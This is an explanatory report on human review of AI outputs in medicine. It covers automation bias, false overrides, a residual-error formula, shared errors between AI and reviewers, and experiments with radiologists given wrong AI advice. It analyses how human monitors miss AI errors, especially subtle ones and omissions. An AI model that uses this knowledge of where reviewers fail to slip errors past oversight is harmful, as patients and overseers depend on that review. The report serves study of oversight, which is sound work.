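# Reviewer expertise and the risk of AI-assisted decisions

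## What reviewing an AI output involves and what reviewer competence means

Human review of AI output is a safeguard in which a person checks an AI system's output before it takes effect and can accept, change or reject it. Hospitals use it for AI readings of scans, and employers use it for AI shortlists of job applicants. The reviewer may be a specialist in the subject, a professional from another field, or a lay reviewer, who has no training in the subject. Most of the experiments on how much this difference affects the final decision come from medicine. Two ordinary medical tasks show what reviewing involves.

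### A chest X-ray and a patient's message

In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (2026), eight radiologists at Changi General Hospital in Singapore reported chest X-rays with a commercial AI tool. The software searches each image for ten kinds of abnormality, including nodules (small spots that can be early cancers), fluid around the lung and an enlarged heart. Each suspected finding appears as a tag, with a heat map over the image and a probability. The radiologist looks at the image, decides whether the finding is really there, and marks agreement or disagreement. Findings the radiologist agrees with go into a report template. The radiologist also has to look, without a tag as a prompt, for whatever the tool does not cover, such as catheters and bone lesions, and type it in before finalising the report.

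Some newer tools draft the whole report for a radiologist to review and sign. In *AI and Chest X-Rays*, the Radiological Society of North America's account of a debate at its 2025 meeting, the Stanford radiologist Eun Kyoung Hong distinguishes these generative models from models that flag abnormalities. The reviewer of a generated report has to check its sentences as well as its findings. Hong's example of a typical fault is a reference to an earlier scan that never took place.

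*Use of a Medical Communication Framework* (Lee, Richards and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at a large medical centre in the American Midwest, where software drafted replies to patients' online messages to their primary care doctors. The doctor reads the patient's message and the draft, then uses the draft, edits it or ignores it. The pilot ran in 2023 and 2024 on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that is now very old, but the routine has since spread. Memorial Hermann (2026), a hospital group in Houston, reported in September that a drafting assistant had helped its care teams write over 55,000 messages. In the Midwestern pilot, the model received only a small part of the medical record. For a general message, it received the patient's name, pharmacy, age, allergies and future appointments. It received medication lists and test results only for clerical requests, such as paperwork. A doctor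 who opened the record would therefore have facts that the draft could not reflect.

*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) prints a draft from a Dutch university hospital beside the reply that the clinician sent. The messages concerned a stool sample, to be tested for calprotectin (a marker of gut inflammation) after a norovirus infection. The draft confirmed that the virus can stay in the stool for up to three weeks after the symptoms, and advised sending the sample after that. This looks fine to a reader who doesn't know what calprotectin is. The clinician agreed about the three weeks but noticed which test the sample was for, told the patient to wait four weeks, and added what would happen if the value came back high.

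Both tasks involve the same steps. The reviewer sees the output, forms a judgement about the case, compares the two, and acts. The order of the first two steps varies, and it probably matters. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a review of AI for finding lung nodules on CT scans, includes software that works either as a "second reader", showing its marks only after the radiologist has finished an ordinary reading, or as a "concurrent reader", showing them during the reading. A drafted reply is nearly always concurrent, since the draft appears next to the question.

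A reviewer who sees the output first may never form a separate judgement, and then only checks whether the output looks plausible. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, contrasts two ways a clinician might use AI in diagnosis. In the first, the clinician forms hypotheses before consulting the system, treats its output as one more piece of evidence and looks into any disagreement. In the second, the clinician starts from the output and settles disagreements by deferring to it. Sánchez presents these as two ends of a scale, not as observed types of doctor.

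Reviewing AI output is a different job from the one most clinicians trained for. In *Understanding the AI Wave*, an issue brief written for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), Biro and Salvador (2025) describe a shift in the clinician's role from decision-maker to AI reviewer. The brief is not AHRQ's official position. Clinicians used to work out the diagnosis or write the letter from scratch. Increasingly, they decide whether to accept, reject or revise one that already exists, and so become the "final filter". Biro and Salvador compare this with aviation, where autopilots turned pilots from operators into monitors in the 1970s and 1980s. Pilots then began to make new kinds of mistakes: they missed warnings, trusted the automation too much and lost manual skill. Aviation needed research, redesign and training to bring these problems under control.

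### How review goes wrong

The most familiar failure is accepting a wrong output. The software tags a nodule, the radiologist agrees, and the "nodule" is a harmless shadow.

Omissions are harder to guard against, because nothing on the screen prompts the reviewer to disagree. One example is a bone lesion outside the tool's ten targets. Another is a drafted reply that never answers the patient's question. Lee and colleagues found such drafts, along with others that were wrong or misdescribed how the clinic works. Reviewers must also look for omissions when AI drafts consultation notes. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, a study of emergency departments, describes doctors who type less but have to spot inaccuracies, omissions and distortions in text they did not write.

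Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake of overriding a correct output. An override is any decision by the reviewer to change or reject an AI output. The purpose of review is to override wrong outputs, but a reviewer who replaces a correct output with a wrong one has made a false override, creating an error that did not exist before. For example, a radiologist makes a false override by dismissing the AI's tag on a real tumour. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight by researchers from several disciplines, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that oversight can introduce inaccuracies and biases of its own. Counting caught errors is therefore not enough to judge a reviewer, because someone who rejects every output will never accept a wrong one but is useless as a reviewer.

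Two tendencies lie behind many of these mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. Suppose a drafted message contains a dangerous dose. A lay reviewer who approves it because they don't know what a safe dose is lacks knowledge of the subject. A pharmacist who finds the number odd but approves it because the system produced it shows automation bias. A course in pharmacology would help only the lay reviewer. The AHRQ brief lists a related tendency, automation complacency, which is poor monitoring of a system that is usually right. Here the main problem is that the reviewer stops looking for evidence.

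The opposite of automation bias is rejecting good algorithmic advice, which psychologists often call algorithm aversion. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use older terms from the study of automation, "misuse" for relying too much on a system and "disuse" for relying on it too little. According to the introduction to the AHRQ brief, clinicians who trust the AI too much save the most time and catch the fewest of its mistakes, while those who trust it too little may spend so long rechecking every output that they gain nothing from it. One person can also do both. Johann Laux, who studies the law of oversight, said on an Oxford Internet Institute podcast that people sometimes rely on a system selectively, when its output fits what they already believed.

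### Four things that people call expertise

"Qualified reviewer" sounds like one property. It covers at least four, and a person can have any of them without the others.

Domain competence is knowledge and practised skill in the subject of the output, such as reading chest X-rays. According to Sánchez, much of clinicians' competence takes the form of "illness scripts", stored patterns that link who gets a disease, how it works and what it looks like. These scripts allow fast recognition, and the expert part is knowing when to check deliberately instead. The idea also applies to other fields. *What Does It Take to Research with AI?* (2026), a review of the skills researchers need, gives the example of a scientist who has a language model summarise a body of studies. The scientist still has to check claims against the original papers, notice where the summary misrepresents a finding, and judge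 whether the synthesis adds anything. Someone from outside the field could do some of the checking but would struggle with that judgement.

AI literacy is knowledge of how AI systems work and fail. The AHRQ brief breaks this down into questions for clinicians to ask about a new tool: how accurate it is, whether it is worse for some groups of patients, whether it hallucinates (produces content with no basis in its input), and in which unusual cases it becomes unreliable. The aim is to give clinicians informed expectations, not to make them engineers. This knowledge helps reviewers decide where to look, but not interpret what they see there. A reviewer may know that the chest X-ray tool ignores bone lesions and still be unable to recognise one. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) argues that AI literacy teaches people to operate existing systems but does little to help them question or redirect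 those systems.

According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), organisations usually give the role of reviewer either to domain experts, who can judge whether an output is accurate, or to oversight experts, who are trained to detect AI failures. These two groups overlook different problems.

Formal credentials (degrees, licences and certificates) show that someone once met a standard, usually for a field much wider than the task at hand. All eight radiologists at Changi were board-certified, but two had subspecialty training in the chest, two in the brain and nervous system, two in body imaging, one in image-guided procedures and one in bones and muscles. A rule requiring "a board-certified radiologist" would treat all eight as interchangeable. A big advantage of credentials is that outsiders can check them, which is presumably why some laws that require a qualified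 reviewer rely on them. Experts can disagree about whether a task needs a particular credential. In the debate that RSNA reported, the radiologist Saurabh Jha argued that reporting chest X-rays no longer requires a medical degree or radiology training, and that AI can do it alone. Warren Gefter, also a radiologist, replied that current models are not accurate or comprehensive enough for that.

Years of experience are easy to count and are used as a proxy for practice, but someone with many years of reading images may be new to reviewing an AI's output. The Changi radiologists had between 9 and 24 years of experience reading plain chest films. That had not given them practice at reviewing an AI's reading of those films, and the hospital gave all of them a training session and a month to get used to the system. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*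 reports the two kinds of experience separately. Its four second readers had 18, 5, 4 and 3 years of experience, and one of them had used the AI tool for two years.

Of the four, domain competence and AI literacy describe what the reviewer can do. Credentials and years of experience are evidence of varying quality about those abilities. On the Oxford Internet Institute podcast, Laux made a related point about training. He said that an organisation can give an overseer two sheets of paper about bias and errors and tick a box, but it would have to test the person afterwards to learn whether the instructions worked.

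### What the reviewer has to work with

None of the four helps much if the reviewer has eleven seconds, no access to the record and a manager who discourages disagreement. Kasneci and Kasneci describe human review that is oversight in name only because the reviewers lack time, evidence or authority. Review failures with these causes are easily mistaken for a lack of skill.

Gaube and colleagues offer a useful way to distinguish reviewer competence from the other things that review requires. Monitoring succeeds only if the relevant information is available and the reviewer notices it and interprets it correctly. Intervening requires a workable intervention and a reviewer with the skill, authority and willingness to carry it out. Competence mainly helps the reviewer notice and interpret information. It can't supply missing information or the authority to overrule an output. In their radiology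 example, the time set aside for checking AI outputs and the channels between front-line and senior radiologists are features of the organisation, regardless of who holds the posts.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* draws on a similar list of four requirements for an effective overseer: the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over their own conduct (not being exhausted or drunk), and the motivation to do the job well. A specialist's training mainly helps meet the knowledge requirement, so an exhausted specialist still fails the requirement for self-control.

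Lee and colleagues had two primary care physicians judge drafts using the patient's message and nothing else from the chart. That was a reasonable way to study communication, and the researchers are open about it. But however skilled the physicians were, they could not have noticed that a draft ignored a drug the patient was taking if the message did not mention the drug. When specialists in an experiment miss an error, the first thing to ask is whether they had the information needed to notice it.

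### Two versions of the claim

People who defend human review tend to slide between two claims.

Institutions rarely say outright that a qualified reviewer makes an AI decision safe, but their assurances rely on that idea. The IT department at Washington University in St. Louis (WashU) explains that its drafting assistant never sends anything to patients by itself, and quotes a director: "There is no automation without clinician approval." In the American Medical Association article *Never terse, always on*, a Dr. Hill discusses the drafts used at the hospital group Ochsner Health and says a human should review the messages because AI makes mistakes. Both expect the reviewer to catch the AI's mistakes before they reach patients, but it is unclear who counts as qualified. At WashU, the reviewer may be the physician or another member of the care team, and Hill reports that staff can handle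 the vast majority of patients' comments. These arrangements may work well, but they differ from having a doctor read every word.

Biro and Salvador point out in the AHRQ brief that the final-filter model assumes people will review effectively and consistently, which they do not always do. Medical Economics has reported that doctors miss serious errors in drafted messages.

The modest claim is that competence changes how many errors remain after review, and which ones. An experiment can test this by giving the same outputs to reviewers of different skill, under the same conditions, and counting the errors that remain. The claim could be true for chest X-rays and false for some other task. It also allows for mixed results. For instance, specialists might accept fewer wrong outputs than generalists but override more correct ones. Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight as a reduction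 in the likelihood and severity of harm, which fits the modest claim better because a reduction can be large or small.

The strong claim requires everything the modest one does, plus a threshold for how much remaining error counts as safe and evidence that real reviewers, with the time and information they actually get, keep error below that level.

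## How reviewer skill changes the expected harm of a decision

The modest and strong claims about qualified reviewers are both about the errors that remain after review. Four rates are enough to estimate how many remain. The AI error rate, e, is the share of outputs that are wrong before review. The catch rate, c, is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer recognises. The repair rate, r, is the share of caught errors that the reviewer replaces with a right answer. The false override rate, f, is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer changes to something wrong.

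### The formula and a worked example

An AI error disappears only if the reviewer catches it and then repairs it, which happens to a share c·r of the errors. The rest, e(1 − c·r), get through. The reviewer also spoils a share f of the outputs that were right to begin with, which adds (1 − e)f. The share of decisions still wrong after review is therefore:

**residual error = e(1 − c·r) + (1 − e)f**

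The repair rate, the share of caught errors that the reviewer corrects properly, is easy to forget. A doctor who catches a wrong dose in a draft but replaces it with another wrong dose leaves the patient no better off.

In this example with invented numbers, an AI system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 500 (5%) are wrong. A specialist catches 70% of the errors, repairs 90% of those and wrongly overrides 1% of the correct outputs. A lay reviewer catches 20% of the errors, repairs half of those and wrongly overrides 3% of the correct outputs.

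| | AI errors missed | Caught but not repaired | False overrides | Total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 500 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Specialist | 150 | 35 | 95 | 280 |
| Lay reviewer | 400 | 50 | 285 | 735 |

The specialist removes nearly half of the errors, while the lay reviewer leaves more wrong decisions than there would have been with no review. False overrides account for 190 of the 455-decision difference between the two reviewers, and a test that counted only caught errors would miss those 190. Even a false override rate of 3% matters because it applies to 9,500 outputs, while the catch rate applies to only 500.

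*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) uses a similar expression in an economic model of workers who hand tasks to AI. When the AI fails, the task still succeeds if the worker detects the failure and does the task correctly, which is c·r in the formula above. The model has no term for false overrides, so checking can never add errors, though it may not be worth the effort.

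### When review adds errors

Review reduces the number of errors if it removes more than it adds, that is, if e·c·r is greater than (1 − e)f. Solving for e gives the break-even error rate:

**e > f / (c·r + f)**

For the specialist in the example, the threshold is 0.01 / 0.64, or about 1.6%. For the lay reviewer it is 0.03 / 0.13, so an AI system would have to be wrong about 23% of the time before this reviewer improved on it. The threshold depends only on the ratio between f and c·r, so halving a reviewer's false overrides lowers it as much as doubling the share of errors they fix.

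The threshold also means that a reviewer who reduces errors with one AI system can increase them with a more accurate successor. Suppose the error rate falls from 5% to 0.5%, so that 50 of 10,000 outputs are wrong. The specialist still fixes 63% of these, leaving about 18, but also still wrongly overrides 1% of the 9,950 correct outputs, which adds about 100 errors. Review therefore raises the total from 50 errors to about 118.

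Something like this happened in an experiment with orthopaedic doctors in Beijing. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, gave 42 physicians 40 written cases, first without help and then with suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was right on 36 of them. Senior and intermediate physicians both did much better with the suggestions, but the seniors ended at an average of 83% and the intermediates at 69%, against 90% for the AI alone. Even if they corrected none of the AI's four errors, the seniors must have ended with a wrong diagnosis in at least 7% of the cases that the AI got right, and the intermediates in at least 24%. Skill clearly affected f, though the exact figures won't carry over to a clinic, because these were rare diseases and the physicians did both rounds on the same day.

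So far every wrong decision has counted the same. Let h₁ be the harm from an AI error that gets through, h₂ the harm from a false override, and k the cost of reviewing one output, all in the same unit. The expected harm per output is then:

**e(1 − c·r)h₁ + (1 − e)f·h₂ + k**

Without review it is simply e·h₁. (An insurer would put claim costs in place of h₁ and h₂.)

Review can reduce total harm even when it creates more errors than it corrects, if the AI's errors are harmful enough. When the AI's error rate is 0.5%, the specialist corrects about 31 errors per 10,000 outputs and creates about 100. Review still reduces total harm, before counting its cost, if an AI error does more than about 3.2 times as much harm as a false override. Suppose the AI's errors are missed tumours, the reviewer's are unnecessary second scans, and these cause ten units and one unit of harm respectively. Then 10,000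 outputs cause 500 units of harm without review and about 285 with it. With the same weights and the original 5% error rate, even the lay reviewer reduces harm slightly, from 5,000 units to 4,785, while the specialist reduces it to 1,945.

The argument that review is worthwhile because some errors do more harm than others is easy to misuse, since wrongly overriding the AI can also do serious harm. When a radiologist dismisses an AI's correct tag on a tumour, the patient is as badly off as if the AI had missed it. Anyone who makes this argument has to show which kind of error reviewers tend to make.

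The time spent on review needs a similar check. If each review takes the specialist two minutes, 10,000 reviews take about 333 hours and prevent a net 220 wrong decisions at the original 5% error rate. That is about 91 minutes per wrong decision avoided, which is little time to spend preventing a missed cancer but a lot for a typing error. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, a paper on how to measure the time that AI saves, recommends reporting a figure of this kind, which he calls the break-even defect cost. In his example, a tool saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks, so it saves time overall only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to fix later. Readers can compare this figure with their own stakes without first agreeing on a price for an error.

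### Which errors the reviewer can catch

The catch rate depends as much on the errors as on the reviewer. Researchers often measure it with seeded errors, which are known mistakes that they place among real outputs. If the seeded errors are easier to spot than real ones, the measured rate will be too high.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the specialist catches 80% of obvious errors and 30% of subtle ones. A test in which four out of five seeded errors are obvious gives a catch rate of 70%, the figure in the worked example. If four out of five of the AI's real errors are subtle, the true catch rate is 40%. The specialist then leaves 415 wrong decisions instead of 280, and the break-even error rate rises from 1.6% to 2.7%. The test overstates the catch rate, even when run correctly, because most of its seeded errors are of a kind this AI seldom makes.

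In several experiments with AI rather than human reviewers, detection varied strongly with the kind of error. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) injected errors ranging from subtle to blatant into papers on astrophysics and machine learning, and for most types of error the detection rate rose with severity. Lijo had an AI model check short financial briefs in which one figure might be wrong. The model caught 89% of errors when the wrong figure belonged to another company in the same brief, which left a visible duplicate. Its detection rates for the other kinds of error ranged from 44% to 67%. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best single system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that no system found were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted something from the paper.

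People may not share LLM judges' particular weakness at catching omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), which reviews the published human figures, reports that physicians checking AI-drafted patient messages caught only about a quarter to a third of omissions and a similar share of factual errors.

A good AI system's errors are probably fairly subtle. *LLM-assisted medical documentation*, a 2025 study in ophthalmology, gives the example of a system that recommends a six-month follow-up for a glaucoma patient who doesn't reliably keep to treatment and should return after three. Six months is a normal interval, so a lay reviewer has no reason to question it, and a doctor from another specialty may not have one either. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Writing*, an opinion piece from May 2026, suggests, without measuring it, that progress in AI may reduce apparent errors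 while producing more that are hard to recognise. If it is right, a catch rate measured on last year's model will overstate the share of errors the same reviewer catches this year, even though the total number of errors has fallen.

### Shared errors

Some of the AI's errors are shared errors, meaning that the reviewer would also have got the case wrong without the AI. The reviewer's own judgement of the case won't help them catch a shared error, but they may still catch it, for instance by looking something up because a sentence in the output seems odd.

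Multiplying the AI's error rate by the doctor's gives the share of cases in which both are wrong only if their errors are independent, meaning that the doctor is equally likely to be wrong whether or not the AI is. For example, if the AI is wrong in 5% of cases and the doctor in 10%, both would be wrong in 0.5% of cases if their errors were independent.

The classic caution against assuming that failures are independent comes from software engineering. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the idea that several separately written programs make a reliable system because the majority will outvote any program that fails. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Their instructors told them not to discuss the work with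 each other. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million test cases. Six versions never failed, and the rest succeeded on more than 99% of the tests. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so that independence would predict, and on two of those tests eight versions failed.

The students had separately made the same mistakes about geometry and numerical precision. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, for example, more than one programmer forgot that the points can form an angle of zero as well as 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson's result concerned one small program. They concluded that using several versions may be less reliable than multiplying the versions' failure probabilities suggests, but not that it is useless.

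The AI and the reviewer will tend to be wrong on the same cases if some cases are harder than others for both, even if they have no contact and reason differently. In another invented example, 90% of cases are easy and 10% are hard. The AI and the reviewer are each wrong on 2% of the easy cases and half of the hard ones, and within each group their errors are independent. Each is then wrong in 6.8% of cases overall. Multiplying their overall error rates suggests that both will be wrong in about 0.5% of cases, but the true figure is 2.5%, because the hard cases alone contribute 10% × 50% × 50%. The reviewer is right in 93% of all cases but in only 63% of those that the AI gets wrong. An ordinary accuracy test would measure the 93%, but the correct value to use in the formula is much closer to 63%.

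Studies that give people and AI the same cases find that they tend to get the same ones wrong. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians' diagnoses with those of five language models on 2,133 written cases. Individual physicians listed the correct diagnosis in 51% of all cases, but in only 30% to 38% of the cases that a given model had missed. The models date from 2023 and early 2024 and are long out of date. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026) found a similar pattern, using online workers rather than clinicians. It collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Groups of three raters were right on 62.5% of the items and Anthropic's Sonnet model on 65.3%. Both were wrong on about 22% of the items, compared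 with the 13% expected if their errors were independent.

Review can work because AI and human reviewers share only some of their mistakes. In *AI for interpreting screening mammograms* (2024), Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues tested two AI models on cancers that two radiologists had overlooked at an earlier screening. The models detected 83% and 80% of these cancers, compared with 90% and 87% of the cancers that screening had detected. The cancers that radiologists missed were therefore somewhat harder for the models too, but the models still found most of them. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (2025) examined 26 cancers on which AI and radiologists had disagreed. The median size was 9 mm for cancers that only the AI missed and 21 mm for those that only the radiologists missed. A radiologist reviewing that AI would add most by looking for small lesions.

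### Measuring the overlap before deployment

Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that each hospital run a paired-error audit before adopting a language model, to measure shared errors on its own cases. A clinician diagnoses each case without seeing the model's answer, and the exact model version the hospital would use gets the same information. Evaluators score both against a reference standard fixed in advance and sort the cases into four groups: both right, only the model wrong, only the clinician wrong, and both wrong. Comparing overall accuracy hides this breakdown, because two models can both be 90% accurate when only one of them fails on the same cases as the clinicians.

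The hypothetical worked example, from October 2026, has 1,000 cases. The clinician alone is wrong in 8.0% of them, the model alone in 6.0%, and both in 1.5%. The clinician's total error rate is therefore 9.5% and the model's is 7.5%. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases. The example's rate of 1.5% is 2.1 times that, so the hospital can't assume the errors are independent.

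The four groups also give rough values for the formula. The clinician was right in 6.0 of the 7.5 percentage points where the model was wrong, so a clinician relying on their own judgement could correct about 80% of the model's errors, compared with 90% if the two made errors independently. The 8.0% of cases where only the clinician was wrong are potential false overrides. A clinician who always replaced the model's answer with their own would be wrong in 9.5% of cases, compared with 7.5% for the model alone, so doing better than the model requires knowing when to accept its answer as well as when to override it.

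The audit needs a surprisingly large number of cases. Amoei and colleagues suggest a rule that blocks deployment if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the rate expected under independence, and that treats the audit as inconclusive if the confidence interval spans this limit. With the error rates in their example, a pair whose errors are independent would pass in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Such a pair makes only about seven shared errors in 1,000 cases, so few that chance can easily look like overlap or hide it. A small audit can still reveal a large overlap, but it can rarely show that there is none. Amoei and colleagues know of no one who has published this four-way breakdown for a hospital's own cases.

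They also want hospitals to repeat the audit with clinicians who can see the model's answers, because seeing them may make the clinicians' judgements less independent of the model's. In Shi and colleagues' data, unaided raters were right on 36.7% of the items that Sonnet got wrong, compared with 20.6% for raters who could see three candidate answers from the model. The comparison was not randomised, but it suggests that estimates from unaided reviewers overstate how many of the model's errors reviewers will correct once they can see its output.

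### How long the reviewer looks

c is fixed in the formula, but how long reviewers check depends on what they expect to find. Lijo models this as a search. If an error is present, finding it takes κ minutes on average, and the chance of having found it after V minutes is 1 − exp(−V/κ). Each further minute adds less to that chance. A missed error leads to lost time later, and a caught one takes time to repair.

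A reviewer who wants to minimise total time, including the time lost to missed errors, should check only if the AI's error rate is above a threshold. The threshold is the time it takes to find an error (κ) divided by the extra time lost when an error is missed rather than repaired. With Lijo's figures of 5 minutes to find an error, 10 to repair it and 600 to deal with a missed one, the threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%. Above it, the best checking time grows with the logarithm of the error rate.

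Reviewer skill affects expected harm through κ, because an expert finds the same error sooner. The table applies Lijo's formulas to his reviewer and to a hypothetical slower reviewer who takes 15 minutes on average to find an error.

| AI error rate | Faster reviewer: minutes of checking | Errors let through | Slower reviewer: minutes of checking | Errors let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8 | 0.85% | 0 | 1.0% |
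| 5% | 8.9 | 0.85% | 10.1 | 2.5% |
| 20% | 15.8 | 0.85% | 30.9 | 2.5% |

The faster reviewer lets through errors in 0.85% of decisions whether the AI is wrong 1% or 20% of the time. As the AI improves, this reviewer rationally spends less time checking, so the improvement saves time but doesn't reduce the number of errors let through. The share of AI errors caught falls from 96% to 15%, though the reviewer has become neither less skilled nor lazy. At an AI error rate of 5%, the slower reviewer works slightly longer than the faster one and still lets through three times as many errors. At 2%, the slower reviewer should not check at all, while the faster one should spend about four minutes. Huang and colleagues reach a related result by a different method. In their model, a tiny difference in the ability to verify can move a worker from careful checking to none.

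Lijo's model is deliberately simple. It assumes at most one error per draft and no false overrides, and the constant 0.85% becomes only approximate if reviewers stop at the first error they find. Whatever the pattern of detection, though, the model implies that a reviewer who overestimates the AI will check less and let more errors through. With the figures above and an AI that is wrong more than about 8.5% of the time, a reviewer who believes the error rate is a tenth of its real value saves about 12 minutes of working time per task, but loses about 33 minutes overall once someone has dealt with the extra errors. A reviewer who believes it is ten times its real value loses only about 7 minutes.

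Lijo tested this on AI reviewers, so the result isn't direct evidence about people. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up each of the nine figures in a brief. The true error rate was 30%. When Lijo told it the true rate, it let no errors through. When he told it the rate was 3%, it checked about seven fewer figures, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. It corrected every error that its lookups exposed, and missed errors only in figures it hadn't looked up.

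Reviewers often don't choose how long they spend checking. According to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), when the number of outputs grows faster than reviewer hours, reviewers skip some outputs or read all of them less thoroughly, and they miss more errors. The paper cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners who get fewer hours per application after a promotion search less and grant more patents, a smaller share of which are valid. The organisation may not notice the decline because it sees only the errors its reviewers catch.

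Before an organisation stops checking drafts, it has to audit enough of them to establish that the error rate is below the threshold. Lijo calculates that it would have to audit 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.85%.

### What competent review leaves behind

A competent reviewer removes the errors that their training lets them recognise, so the remaining errors are not a random sample of the AI's errors. In the invented example with easy and hard cases, hard cases make up 10% of the work but account for about 74% of the AI's errors and almost 99% of the errors that the AI and the reviewer share. In the Beijing experiment, most of the intermediate physicians had also missed all four of the cases that the AI failed on when they diagnosed them unaided.

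Adding reviewers helps less with these cases than with others. When Zöller and colleagues pooled the diagnoses of five physicians, the list contained the correct diagnosis in 78% of all cases, but in only 55% to 65% of those that a model had missed. Agreement between an AI and a specialist on a hard case is also weak reassurance, since they may both be wrong.

False overrides, by contrast, occur in cases the AI had right, and they cluster where the reviewer is weak, which for a lay reviewer could be almost anywhere. In the first worked example, the specialist leaves 185 AI errors uncorrected, probably mostly hard ones, and introduces 95 new errors. The lay reviewer leaves 450 AI errors uncorrected, many of which a specialist would have spotted, and introduces 285.

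## Specialists and less specialised clinicians given wrong AI advice

Researchers can measure how much a reviewer's skill matters by giving people of different skill levels the same wrong advice and counting how often each group still reaches the right answer. That proportion is c·r in the formula for residual error. Researchers can also use cases with correct advice to measure the false override rate, f. Most of these experiments use medical images and compare clinicians who read such images for a living with doctors or students who read them less often.

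### Chest X-rays and mammograms

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians trained in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Everyone saw the same eight X-rays online, each with a short patient description and a suggested diagnosis. For each participant, two of the eight suggestions, chosen at random, were wrong. Human experts wrote all the suggestions, but the researchers told some participants that the advice came from an AI system and the others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

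Among the radiologists, 27.5% gave a wrong diagnosis both times they received wrong advice, compared with 41.7% of the other physicians. Another 28.3% of the radiologists and 17.3% of the others got both cases right, and the rest got one right. Radiologists therefore did better when the advice was wrong, but they still reached the right diagnosis in only about 50% of these cases, compared with about 38% for the other physicians.

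Both groups were far more accurate when the advice was right, by 40.1 percentage points for the radiologists and 37.5 for the others. This puts their accuracy with right advice at roughly 90% and 75%. The radiologists were therefore ahead by about 15 points when the advice was right and 13 points when it was wrong. They were better at reading chest X-rays, but these figures give no evidence that they were also especially resistant to wrong advice.

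A quarter of the suggestions were wrong. After review, about 20% of the radiologists' diagnoses were wrong, as were about 34% of the other physicians'. The other physicians did worse than the advice they were reviewing because they so often rejected it when it was right (f was about 25% for them and 10% for the radiologists). Another set of eight X-rays could give quite different numbers.

Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from an AI, but the label made no significant difference to their diagnoses. Doctors' stated opinions of AI are therefore a poor guide to how far they will follow it. Radiologists also lowered their ratings for wrong advice much more than the other physicians did. Some radiologists may have noticed that a suggestion was poor without working out the right diagnosis.

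Gaube and colleagues call a physician "susceptible" if they were wrong both times they received wrong advice. Many of these physicians had fairly high overall accuracy. More experienced radiologists made more correct diagnoses, but neither years of experience nor anything else the researchers measured predicted who would be susceptible. The term is slightly too strong, because the experiment had no group that worked without advice, and some of these physicians might have missed the diagnoses anyway. In two of the cases where wrong advice did the most damage, the disease was behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, where readers often overlook it.

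*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found a larger effect of experience. Radiologists at three levels of experience graded mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, presented as the output of an AI system. When the suggestion was right, the inexperienced radiologists gave the correct grade 79.7% of the time and the very experienced ones 82.3%. When it was wrong, these figures fell to 19.8% and 45.5%.

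The two groups were almost equally accurate when the AI's suggestions were right, but 26 percentage points apart when they were wrong. With the chest X-rays, by contrast, the specialists' lead hardly changed. Experience seems to have protected mammogram readers against wrong suggestions in particular, but only partly, since the very experienced readers still got more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions wrong.

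However, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers did not compare these results with the radiologists' performance without AI. Correct suggestions may have helped the inexperienced readers perform better than they could alone. If so, part of the 26-point difference is an ordinary difference in skill that the correct suggestions had hidden.

### Studies that also measured unaided performance

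Later studies mostly had the same people judge the same cases with and without AI, which makes it easier to separate skill from susceptibility.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists in Munich look for aneurysms in 20 brain scans. An aneurysm is a bulge in an artery that can burst and cause a severe bleed. Three of the radiologists were residents with a year or less in neuroradiology, three were board-certified radiologists and three were board-certified neuroradiologists. Each read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with a commercial AI tool and once without. In ten of the scans, the AI had marked something harmless, such as a loop in a blood vessel, as an aneurysm.

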